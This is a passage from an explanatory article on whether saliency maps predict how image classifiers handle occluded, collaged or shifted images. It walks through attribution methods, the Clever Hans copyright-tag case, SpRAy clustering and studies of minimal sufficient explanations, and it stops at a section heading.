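# Saliency maps as predictors of how image classifiers handle occluded, collaged and unusual images

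## What a saliency map shows and what it is asked to predict

A saliency map scores each region of an image by its influence on a computer vision model's output. Researchers have used such maps since about 2013 to inspect image classifiers, and many expect a model to handle new scenes well if the highest-scoring region lies on the object, and poorly if it lies on the background. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from this assumption, which they had met in earlier medical imaging papers, but reported evidence against it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Researchers still make this assumption. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes a classifier that learned from one photo collection and reached 96.63% accuracy on another, compared with 91.92% for its strongest competitor, and attributes such gains to training that aligned the saliency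 maps with relevant regions.

### Classifiers, confidence and distribution shift

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score $S_c$ for each class $c$ on a fixed list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class it gives the highest probability, and engineers usually take that probability as the model's confidence. High confidence doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria note in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) that chest X-ray classifiers make many of their errors at a new hospital with as much confidence as their correct answers.

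Developers train an image classifier on labelled pictures, called training data, instead of writing rules for telling a cat from a dog. A procedure repeatedly compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After training, developers measure accuracy on test data, which are pictures kept out of training but usually drawn from the same source.

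Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (December 2022) presents two cat-and-dog classifiers with nearly equal results on 50 test images. Every cat photo in that set had a small watermark in the corner. On photos without watermarks, one of the classifiers predicted "dog" almost every time. It had learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the class.

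Removing the watermarks is a simple case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given later. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembles 29 datasets with shifts in background, artistic style, camera location, image corruption and other properties. An out-of-distribution input is a single image of a kind that the training data rarely or never contained. A model's coverage of an object is the range of ways the object can appear for which the model still answers correctly. The watermark classifier's coverage of cats excluded nearly every cat without a watermark. People who use a saliency map as a forecast are trying to predict coverage.

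### Four attribution methods

Attribution methods are the procedures that produce saliency maps. The easiest to follow is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object or using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photo, ran the classifier again at every position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. If $x$ is the photo and $x^{(ij)}$ the same photo with the square at position $(i,j)$, the map shows the drop:

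$$M_{ij} = P_c(x) - P_c(x^{(ij)})$$

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the classifier's probability for "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and its top prediction became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but the ball was visible. Occlusion is slow because one map takes hundreds of runs, and Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, adds that the shape and filling of the patch are arbitrary. Patch size can also decide the result. When Google PAIR used a finer grid, occlusion stopped marking a watermark because each small box left the rest of it visible.

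Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman replaced the many runs with a single backward calculation, the input gradient. Close to a given image $x_0$, a straight-line approximation describes the class score fairly well:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Each entry of the vector $w$ gives how fast the class score would rise if one colour value of one pixel increased slightly. To compute $w$, one runs the image through the network, takes the score of one class before softmax, and backpropagates from that score to the image. The brightness of each pixel in the map is the largest absolute value of $w$ across its colour channels, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$.

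The gradient's weakness is that it measures only the effect of small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so it assigns the input no importance, although setting the input back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a classifier's cat score has levelled off, the saliency map can leave the cat's ears dark even if they were decisive for the score.

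Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs this is usually plain black. The contribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output under study. In practice one blends the black image into the photo in 20 to 300 small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies by the difference between photo and baseline. For the flat function above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average of one half times the difference of 2 gives 1, which is the full change. This always works out: the contributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The baseline has a price, though. A pixel as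 dark as the baseline has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no credit whatever the network does with it, so against a black baseline the fur of a black cat all but vanishes from the map.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward calculation before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter in the last such layer yields a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid of $Z$ cells, uses the averages as weights, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU operation):

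$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Software then stretches the grid, which was 14 by 14 cells in the networks of 2016, over the photo. The resulting map shows the area around the ears but not their outline. For a photo with a cat and a dog, the method produces clearly different maps for the two classes.

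Saliency methods can disagree about the same classification. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a dog guarding a book, which a network classified as "greyhound" with 35% probability. The input gradient highlighted the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. There is no ground truth for deciding which map is right, and a method's performance on one network is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight networks and ranked them on each network by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order.

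### Why an attention map is something else

Many current classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer each token takes in information from the others, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each image:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are three transformations of the tokens, $d$ is their length, and $O$ is the output. Each row of $A$ lists how much one token draws from every other. An attention map shows the row for the token that feeds the final answer, drawn over the photo, and it looks just like a saliency map.

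The class score does not appear in $A$. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that the weights leave out the values $V$ and all the other layers, so a patch can have a large weight and still contribute nothing to the score for "cat". A common extension, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together, but it also gives the same map for an image whatever the class. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods under small changes to the image, but its brightest point fell inside the object's box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point.

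Newer methods bring back the class score. For instance, Jo (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, weights the rollout by gradients of the decision. On medical images, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, found attention maps generally better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods built for transformers. Method names are unreliable here. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), several papers apply the name Grad-CAM to calculations that weight attention entries directly, without taking a weighted sum of feature maps.

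### From one map to a forecast

Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for a photo taken in a living room, and the saliency map is bright on the ears. Getting from there to a prediction about other photos takes a chain of inference:

1. The map shows what the model used on this image.
2. The model uses the same evidence on other images.
3. So it fails where that evidence is missing or misplaced.

All the formulas above take one image as input, so at best they support the opening claim. To predict how the model handles other images, we have to assume that it learned in training to use the same evidence in them.

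If a hat hides the cat's ears, the chain of reasoning predicts that the cat score will drop and that the classifier may well answer wrongly. The prediction fails if the whiskers and muzzle are enough on their own for the classifier to recognize the cat, and a photo often contains several regions that would each suffice.

A saliency map that highlights a cat's ears shows a location, but not whether the classifier used the ears' pointed outline, the texture of their fur, or their position above a cat's face. Pasting the ears onto a dog would preserve only some of these features, so the map alone is not enough to predict that the classifier will answer "cat", or even give "cat" a much higher score. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Google researchers trained an image generator to alter one attribute at a time and recorded how a cat-and-dog classifier's probability changed. Pointed or dropped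 ears were among the attributes with the largest effect, along with eye shape and an open or closed mouth. *Explaining in Style* also notes that saliency maps show which areas to change to affect the answer, but not how to change them.

In the last case, the ears stay in view and the cat is moved to a snowfield. The chain predicts a correct answer because the background was dark in the map, but the dark area showed only that slightly altering this particular sofa, or covering part of it with a grey square, would hardly have moved the score. Snow could still count heavily as evidence for "dog" if the training data contained many sled dogs.

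### Three uses and one yardstick

People use these forecasts in three ways, which need different amounts of evidence. The least demanding is finding a shortcut the classifier has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. Here the map only has to point to a possible shortcut, which someone can then check.

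Using saliency maps to rank models by their expected accuracy under distribution shift is harder, because it requires predictions about images nobody has yet seen. The same 2016 paper concluded that maps help users trust the model that generalises better. Its 54 online workers compared maps from two networks that had given the same correct answers, and on average they rated the more accurate network as more reliable. However, both networks' accuracy was measured on photos from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment did not involve a shift.

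The hardest use of a saliency map is flagging individual errors. A hospital that runs a classifier on a new patient's image has no correct label to compare with, and would like a warning if the answer is probably wrong.

For all three, there are easier or more direct sources of information. Every answer comes with a confidence score, and anyone who can edit a picture can hide the ears and run the classifier again. A saliency map is therefore useful for prediction if it provides more information than the model's confidence or a direct test on altered images.

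Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help detect individual errors, using two classifiers, X-rays from three sites and 303,768 decisions per classifier. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added that number to an error detector built from confidence and tuned at the training hospital. They scored the detector by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the maps never raised the AUC by more than 0.011.

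Confidence can be a less reliable predictor in other settings. Yu and colleagues used 1,444 trained models to test ten ways of estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. Several of these methods rely on confidence, including one that predicts accuracy as the share of images whose confidence exceeds a learned threshold. Most of the ten did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, so a saliency map might still help when the task is to rank models.

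A direct test is harder for a saliency map to beat, because it measures what the map is supposed to predict. But someone must first decide what to alter in the image, and a map can help with that. For example, a bright corner in the map can suggest altering the watermark there. Occlusion maps are harder to compare with direct tests because they are made from direct tests, in which a grey square covers part of the image. They therefore count as predictions only for changes that the square did not make.

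## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

In one well-known case, a saliency map led researchers to predict correctly how a classifier would respond to altered images. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-standing computer vision benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, adding more tests and a method for searching a whole dataset.

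One of the two classifiers was a neural network first trained on a much larger photo collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of a photo numerically, summarises the descriptions in one long list of numbers, and applies a separate yes-or-no rule for each of 20 classes. The two were nearly equal at recognising horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks horse photos above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

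### Tracing the score back to the pixels

The researchers made their saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This attribution method divides the class score itself among the pixels. LRP starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each unit hands its share of the score, called relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

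Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, typically the activation of $i$ multiplied by the connecting weight. If unit $j$ has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance is the same in every layer, so the values of all pixels $p$ add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

Bach and colleagues had to adapt the rule to the Fisher vector classifier. Their version spreads the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which makes the maps coarse. Positive and negative contributions can also nearly cancel and leave a tiny denominator, so the researchers added a constant to it, which meant that the relevance values no longer summed exactly to the score. To check the maps, they replaced parts of the image data with random values, starting with the most relevant parts. The score fell faster than when they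 chose the parts at random.

### Removing the tag, and pasting it onto a car

On horse photos, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay mostly in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. About one-fifth of the horse photos in both the training and test data had such a tag, and nobody had reported it in almost a decade. Testing could not reveal the shortcut because it worked on the test photos too.

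Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag by removing it from one image and adding it to another. When they edited the tag out of a horse photo, the classifier no longer classified the photo as a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. The classifier did not classify a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse until they pasted the tag into the corner.

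The car test is the more convincing of the two. Editing a photo can lower a score by damaging the picture, but damage is very unlikely to make a classifier label a car as a horse. The researchers also compared how the two classifiers did on test photos of horses with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the tag made little difference to the network. All of these tests used altered or regrouped images to check a hypothesis that came from the map, and the results supported it.

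Researchers call this kind of failure a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). People discovered this in much the same way, by noticing that Hans could not answer when he could not see a face.

The tag does not explain all of the classifier's correct answers. Four-fifths of the horse photos had no tag, so the classifier could not have reached an average precision of 80% by recognising only the tagged ones. Many of the untagged photos came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied partly on the hurdles. The map of one tagged photo would not have shown this.

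### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

Looking through thousands of maps by eye is slow, and a rare strategy is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person has to inspect only a few examples from each group. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photo.
2. Shrink each map to 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance inside each cell.
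3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix $W$, with $w_{ij}=1$ for a linked pair and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links.
5. Use the eigenvalues to judge how many groups there are, sort the maps into them, and look at examples.

The eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are, because each group with no links to the others adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero. A sudden jump after the fourth eigenvalue, for instance, suggests four groups. The researchers rescaled $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

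SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in a portrait-format photo, and a tag in a landscape-format photo. The same analysis found only one connected group in the photos themselves and only one in the network's maps. The tag is too small to affect how similar two photos look, but it dominates the Fisher vector classifier's maps.

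SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound in the horse comparison. The network accepts only square images, so the software had extended each photo by copying the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane photos this often produced plain blue strips, and one group of aeroplane maps was bright on those strips. The researchers had missed this earlier when they checked maps of all 20 classes by eye.

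They again altered the images. Filling the strips with random noise reduced the aeroplane score more than any other filling they tried, and plain sky-blue strips raised it in photos without an aeroplane. Strips at the top and bottom raised the score more than strips at the sides, which matched the maps, where the top and bottom edges were brighter. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves, so this dependence was weaker than the one on the tag.

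### Why the tag was easy to catch

The tag was visible and confined to one small area, so a bright corner on the map pointed to the tag and little else. The tag did not overlap the horse, so the researchers could tell the two apart on the map and remove one without changing the other. A copyright notice also obviously has nothing to do with whether an image shows a horse.

Saliency maps can reveal large shortcuts as well as small ones. They showed that the same classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them, which fills much of the lower half of a photo. When the researchers tested the classifier on an image of a shipwreck lying on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

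Cues on the object are harder to judge. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier recognized sheep by the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape. They had also measured reliance on background by dividing the average relevance outside the box around an object by the average inside it. Sheep had a low ratio, which is desirable. But the classifier might still fail on a shorn sheep, and a reader couldn't tell this from a map that is bright on the sheep.

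In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on shortcuts that lack some of the tag's convenient properties. They used five datasets, four of them in two versions each. Each of those eight versions had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in one class had one value of the cue, and 98% of those in the other class had the opposite value. That left eight training images in each of the two rare combinations of class and cue. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural imbalance.

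A network trained on the symmetric version of the simplest dataset correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance as the training images. Its accuracy on balanced test images was 51.1%, and only 1.8% in the worst of the four combinations. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations before and after applying the repair method that was most successful overall, and how well SpRAy sorted the images by cue.

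| What the network should use | Shortcut | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | SpRAy's sorting, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% | 82–100% correct |
| Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 20–99% correct |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | No usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 55.3% | 78.7% | Usable for one class only |
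| Cell layers of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 83.9% | 63–97% correct |

The watermark is the feature most similar to the copyright tag, and Delzer and Bender had expected better results for it. But every face in their dataset had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with an opaque watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. Gender was even harder because it shows in the hair, chin, eyebrows and make-up at once. The small size of the groups probably added to the difficulty, since each made up 2% of a class, while one-fifth of the horse photos had the tag.

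Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so Delzer and Bender, who knew which cue they were looking for, outlined the groups by hand on plots of the maps. They doubted that someone who didn't know the cue could have done this. SpRAy also picked out cues they had not planned, such as a black bar across some tissue images and the background colour of the portraits. These may well have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in such small samples.

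The repair in the table, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not use saliency maps. It alters each image slightly so that the network's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If the only change to a face image is a more opaque watermark, the altered image goes back into the training data with its old label. This method had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, even though its four competitors received the true value of the cue for the images they used. The competitors usually did worse when they used SpRAy's labels instead. However, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, and a hospital would need an expert for that role. The method left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% on one version of the tissue images.

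### Several shortcuts in one dataset

SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance lies, and a person then decides which groups reflect shortcuts. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) automated part of that decision for cases where the auditor already suspects a particular cue. They trained the model under audit on data in which cue and class strongly coincided, a reference model for the same task on roughly balanced data, and a third model to predict the cue itself, such as gender.

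For each test image, they divided the three saliency maps into a grid and ranked the cells by relevance. This gave the lists $u$ for the audited model, $w$ for the reference model and $v$ for the cue model. They then removed from $u$ and $v$ whatever a straight-line fit on $w$ could predict, and correlated the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

A high value means the audited model's map resembles the cue model's map in ways the task does not account for. Each cell's contribution to the correlation shows where the resemblance lies. Swapping the roles of $v$ and $w$ gives the corresponding map for the task. They then sorted these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image could fit several.

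They applied the method to faces, birds, tissue, skin lesions and chest X-rays, using two network designs. The accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups was 24 to 42 percentage points for the audited models and 3 to 28 for the reference models. Some patterns contained many errors. In one pattern from the face dataset, the audited model misjudged the hair colour in nine of the ten most typical images, and nine of the ten showed men.

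To test whether the patterns could guide an inspection, Achara and colleagues measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half. The top fifth of the ranking contained well over a fifth of the errors. This is better than selecting images at random, but random selection is a weaker baseline than selection by the model's confidence. The procedure requires labels for the suspected cue and a set of images with known errors, so it would not have revealed a copyright tag that nobody had thought of.

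The researchers also covered the cells the maps had marked, one-eighth of the image at a time. Hiding task cells reduced accuracy more than hiding random cells in nearly every case. Hiding shortcut cells often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but the gap between subgroups narrowed in some datasets and widened in others. It widened for the birds, even though their shortcut was simply the land or water behind them. Suppressing the shortcut regions inside the network while amplifying the task regions worked better and generally narrowed the gap. Achara and colleagues don't regard the covering tests as conclusive, partly because covered images differ from anything in the training data and the patches themselves can change the classifier's answer.

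## Photographs with parts of the object hidden

Suppose two classifiers both assign a probability of 0.95 to "goldfinch" for a photo of a goldfinch. Classifier A gives 0.95 as long as the head or the tail is visible, and 0.05 otherwise. Classifier B gives 0.95 only when both are visible. To make an occlusion map, we hide only one part at a time, so we leave out the test in the last row of the table, where both parts are hidden.

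| Hidden | A's probability | A's drop | B's probability | B's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Tail | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Head and tail | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A's map is blank because the head and the tail each make up for the loss of the other, while B's map is bright on both. A branch that covers both parts lowers A's probability to 0.05, so we would be wrong to predict from A's blank map that it can recognize the bird whichever parts are hidden.

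Switching to another attribution method doesn't solve the problem. Let $h$ and $t$ be 1 when the head and the tail are visible, and 0 when they are not. Two simple formulas reproduce the table:

$$A = 0.05 + 0.90\,(h + t - ht), \qquad B = 0.05 + 0.90\,ht$$

With both parts visible, the gradient for the head is $0.90(1-t) = 0$ in A and $0.90\,t = 0.90$ in B, so input gradients give the same two maps as occlusion. Integrated gradients average the slope while both parts fade in together, which gives 0.45 for each part in both classifiers. A's map is no longer blank, but it is identical to B's, even though hiding only the head would ruin B's answer and leave A's unchanged.

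*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer with everything else masked, and necessary if masking only that set changes the answer. In these terms, the head and the tail are each sufficient but not necessary for A, and each necessary but not sufficient for B. A complete explanation must be both sufficient and necessary, and here it would consist of the head and tail together for either classifier. To tell A from B, we need a list of all the separate sets of parts that are sufficient.

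### Searching for every sufficient region

The same problem can arise with real photographs. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) found three regions in a photo of a goldfinch that were each enough on their own for VGGNet, a convolutional network from 2014, to classify the image as "goldfinch" with high confidence. Two ordinary saliency maps of the photo did not show that any one of these regions was enough.

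To find out how common this is, the researchers took photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and divided each into a 7 by 7 grid. They then ran the network with different combinations of the 49 patches blacked out. They were looking for minimal sufficient explanations. A minimal sufficient explanation is a smallest set of patches that alone gives the model at least 90% of its confidence on the full image. If $f_c(x)$ is the confidence in class $c$ for the full image $x$, a set $N$ qualifies when

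$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x)\ \text{ for every smaller set } n \subset N$$

"Smallest" means only that removing any patch would make the set insufficient. The same photo can have one minimal sufficient explanation with three patches and another with nine.

A grid of 49 patches allows more than 500 trillion combinations, so Shitole and colleagues used a beam search, which follows a limited number of promising sets at once:

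1. Take the few patches that a saliency map ranks highest, and treat each as the start of a set.
2. Make 15 longer versions of each set by adding, one at a time, the highest-ranked patches it lacks.
3. Run the network on all of them and keep the sets with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the sets reach 90% of the full image's confidence.

The search took 11 to 28 seconds per photo, depending on how many sets it followed, while Grad-CAM took 3 seconds. The search can miss sets in places that the initial saliency map ranks low.

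About 80% of the images had a minimal sufficient explanation of at most ten patches, or 20% of the image's area. Ten or fewer patches chosen by Grad-CAM were sufficient for only about half of the images. The same was true of I-GOS, an attribution method that looks for a small area whose blurring lowers the class score most. A single map therefore often misses a small sufficient region where one exists.

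The paper's figures for the number of separate explanations per image are inconsistent. With the widest search, the average image had 1.87 explanations that shared no patches, and the most common number was two. Yet in the breakdown of the same search, 79% of images had exactly one and only 18% had two or more. If two explanations may share one patch, the average is 4.51, but the breakdown has 59% of images with one and 31% with two to five. Neither average can come from its breakdown. Li (2021), reviewing the project a year later in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, put the share of images with more than one explanation at about 30% when one shared patch is allowed. This matches the breakdown, so the lower figures are probably right. VGGNet would then resemble classifier A on a sizeable minority of photos.

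Square patches also cut across the parts of an object. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) keeps the 90% rule and the beam search but replaces the squares with superpixels, irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

### Predicting which half-hidden photo keeps its label

Shitole and colleagues arranged their results in a diagram called a structured attention graph. It starts at the top with three minimal sufficient explanations that overlap as little as possible. Each one branches down into copies with one patch removed, then two, and so on, each labelled with the network's confidence. A branch ends once the confidence falls below 40%.

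One graph shows why VGGNet mistook a seashore photograph for a shopping cart. A fence on the shore looked like the wire of a cart. The fence alone gave 52% confidence in "shopping cart", and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough. A saliency map that was bright on both would not have shown that only the fence could produce much of the confidence by itself.

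The researchers then tested whether the graphs help people predict the network's answers. They randomly assigned 60 engineering students to three groups, which received Grad-CAM maps, I-GOS maps or structured attention graphs. Each student was asked about ten photos from ten classes. For each photo, the student saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network would be more likely to put in the same class as the original. Students answered first without an explanation and then again with one. The graphs did not include any of the patch combinations used in the questions.

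Guessing would give five correct answers out of ten. Students with Grad-CAM maps averaged 5.3, those with I-GOS maps 5.4, and those with graphs 8.6. According to Li, accuracy without any explanation was 57%, so students did slightly worse with either kind of saliency map, though not significantly. Students with maps were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those with graphs were more confident when they were right, but took longer.

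A further 40 students tested two reduced versions of the graph. In the full version, clicking on one of the two options highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. One group of about 20 had no highlighting, and the other had highlighting but saw only the top row of explanations. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full graph, though the group without highlighting still scored higher than students with either kind of saliency map. Li adds that an early version of the graph did not improve accuracy because students spent much of their time matching patches by eye. Highlighting the similar cases raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

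The graphs show the network's confidence on partly hidden versions of a photo, and the questions are about other partly hidden versions of the same photo, so a student could find the most similar case in the graph and read off its confidence. The importance of highlighting supports this interpretation, because highlighting makes similar cases easier to find. A score of 8.6 is therefore weak evidence that the students understood the classifier in a way that would help them with a new photo. Running the network on the two images would also answer each question without a graph.

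However, the objection doesn't explain why the saliency maps did so badly. I-GOS also makes its maps by hiding parts of the photo, and its users scored 5.4. It reduces the results to one number per location, which loses the information about which combinations of parts are enough. The choice of photos limits the result more seriously. Li says the study used images with several explanations, on which a single map should be least helpful. The maps might have done better on the other roughly two-thirds of ImageNet, but the study does not show by how much.

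### Networks that add up parts and networks that switch between them

A third hypothetical classifier, C, recognises ten parts of the bird. It starts from a probability of 0.05 and adds 0.09 for every part it can see. Hiding one part lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.86, and hiding five lowers it to 0.50. Its occlusion map is faint, with a drop of only 0.09 for each part, but for C, adding up these drops predicts the effect of hiding several parts.

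Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, looked for both kinds of behaviour in 13 networks. They call a network compositional if, like C, it builds its confidence from many parts at once, so that losing one part lowers that confidence only slightly. A disjunctive network, like A, has several small sets of parts, any one of which is enough for a confident classification, but a set quickly loses its effect when a patch is missing.

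They ran a beam search on 5,000 ImageNet photos, this time blurring the hidden patches instead of blacking them out. They then removed patches one after another from every minimal sufficient explanation and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half of the full image's confidence. They called these sets sub-explanations. The table gives averages per photo for six of the networks.

| Network | Design | Minimal sufficient explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations |
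|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with features borrowed from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer that learned from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Transformer that learned from a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

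Distillation trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. DeiT-S and its distilled version have nearly the same design, but distillation cut the number of sub-explanations by four-fifths and made the explanations smaller and more numerous. On this measure, the distilled transformers behave more like ResNet50 than like the other transformers. These results are averages, and photos vary a lot. On many photos, all the networks have only a few explanations of similar size.

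The counts somewhat exaggerate the differences. A set of 8 patches has 254 smaller subsets and a set of 12 has 4,094, so a few photos with large sets can dominate an average. But set size probably doesn't fully explain the differences, since ResNet50 and DeiT-S have explanations of similar average size and their counts differ by a factor of eight. The ranking also held after retraining. Three new copies of DeiT-S averaged 3,731 sub-explanations, give or take about 1,260, and three new copies of its distilled version averaged 432.

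The researchers had expected the difference to come from the choice between convolution and attention. To find the cause, they rebuilt and retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Smaller windows, which let each unit draw on less of the image, reduced the counts by about 40%, to 3,090 and 4,276. Changing the normalisation had a larger effect.

Normalisation rescales a network's activations between layers. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels (the outputs of different filters) together. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. When the researchers switched the rebuilt networks to batch normalisation, the counts fell by another 78%, to 673 and 943, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. With group normalisation, which rescales several channels together, both counts rose above 7,000.

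Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the answer, so hiding the patch that activates one of them greatly reduces the classifier's confidence. In activations from the last part of the rebuilt networks, the strongest channels stood out much more under batch normalisation, which fits this idea.

*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) links predictions based on more evidence to higher accuracy, but among the 13 networks, the number of explanations is only loosely related to accuracy. The two older convolutional networks had the fewest explanations and the lowest accuracy. However, LeViT-256 and Nest-T, a transformer, were about equally accurate on ImageNet photos (81.6% and 81.5%), although LeViT-256 had 12.6 explanations per photo and Nest-T had 7.2.

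### Half of the photo removed

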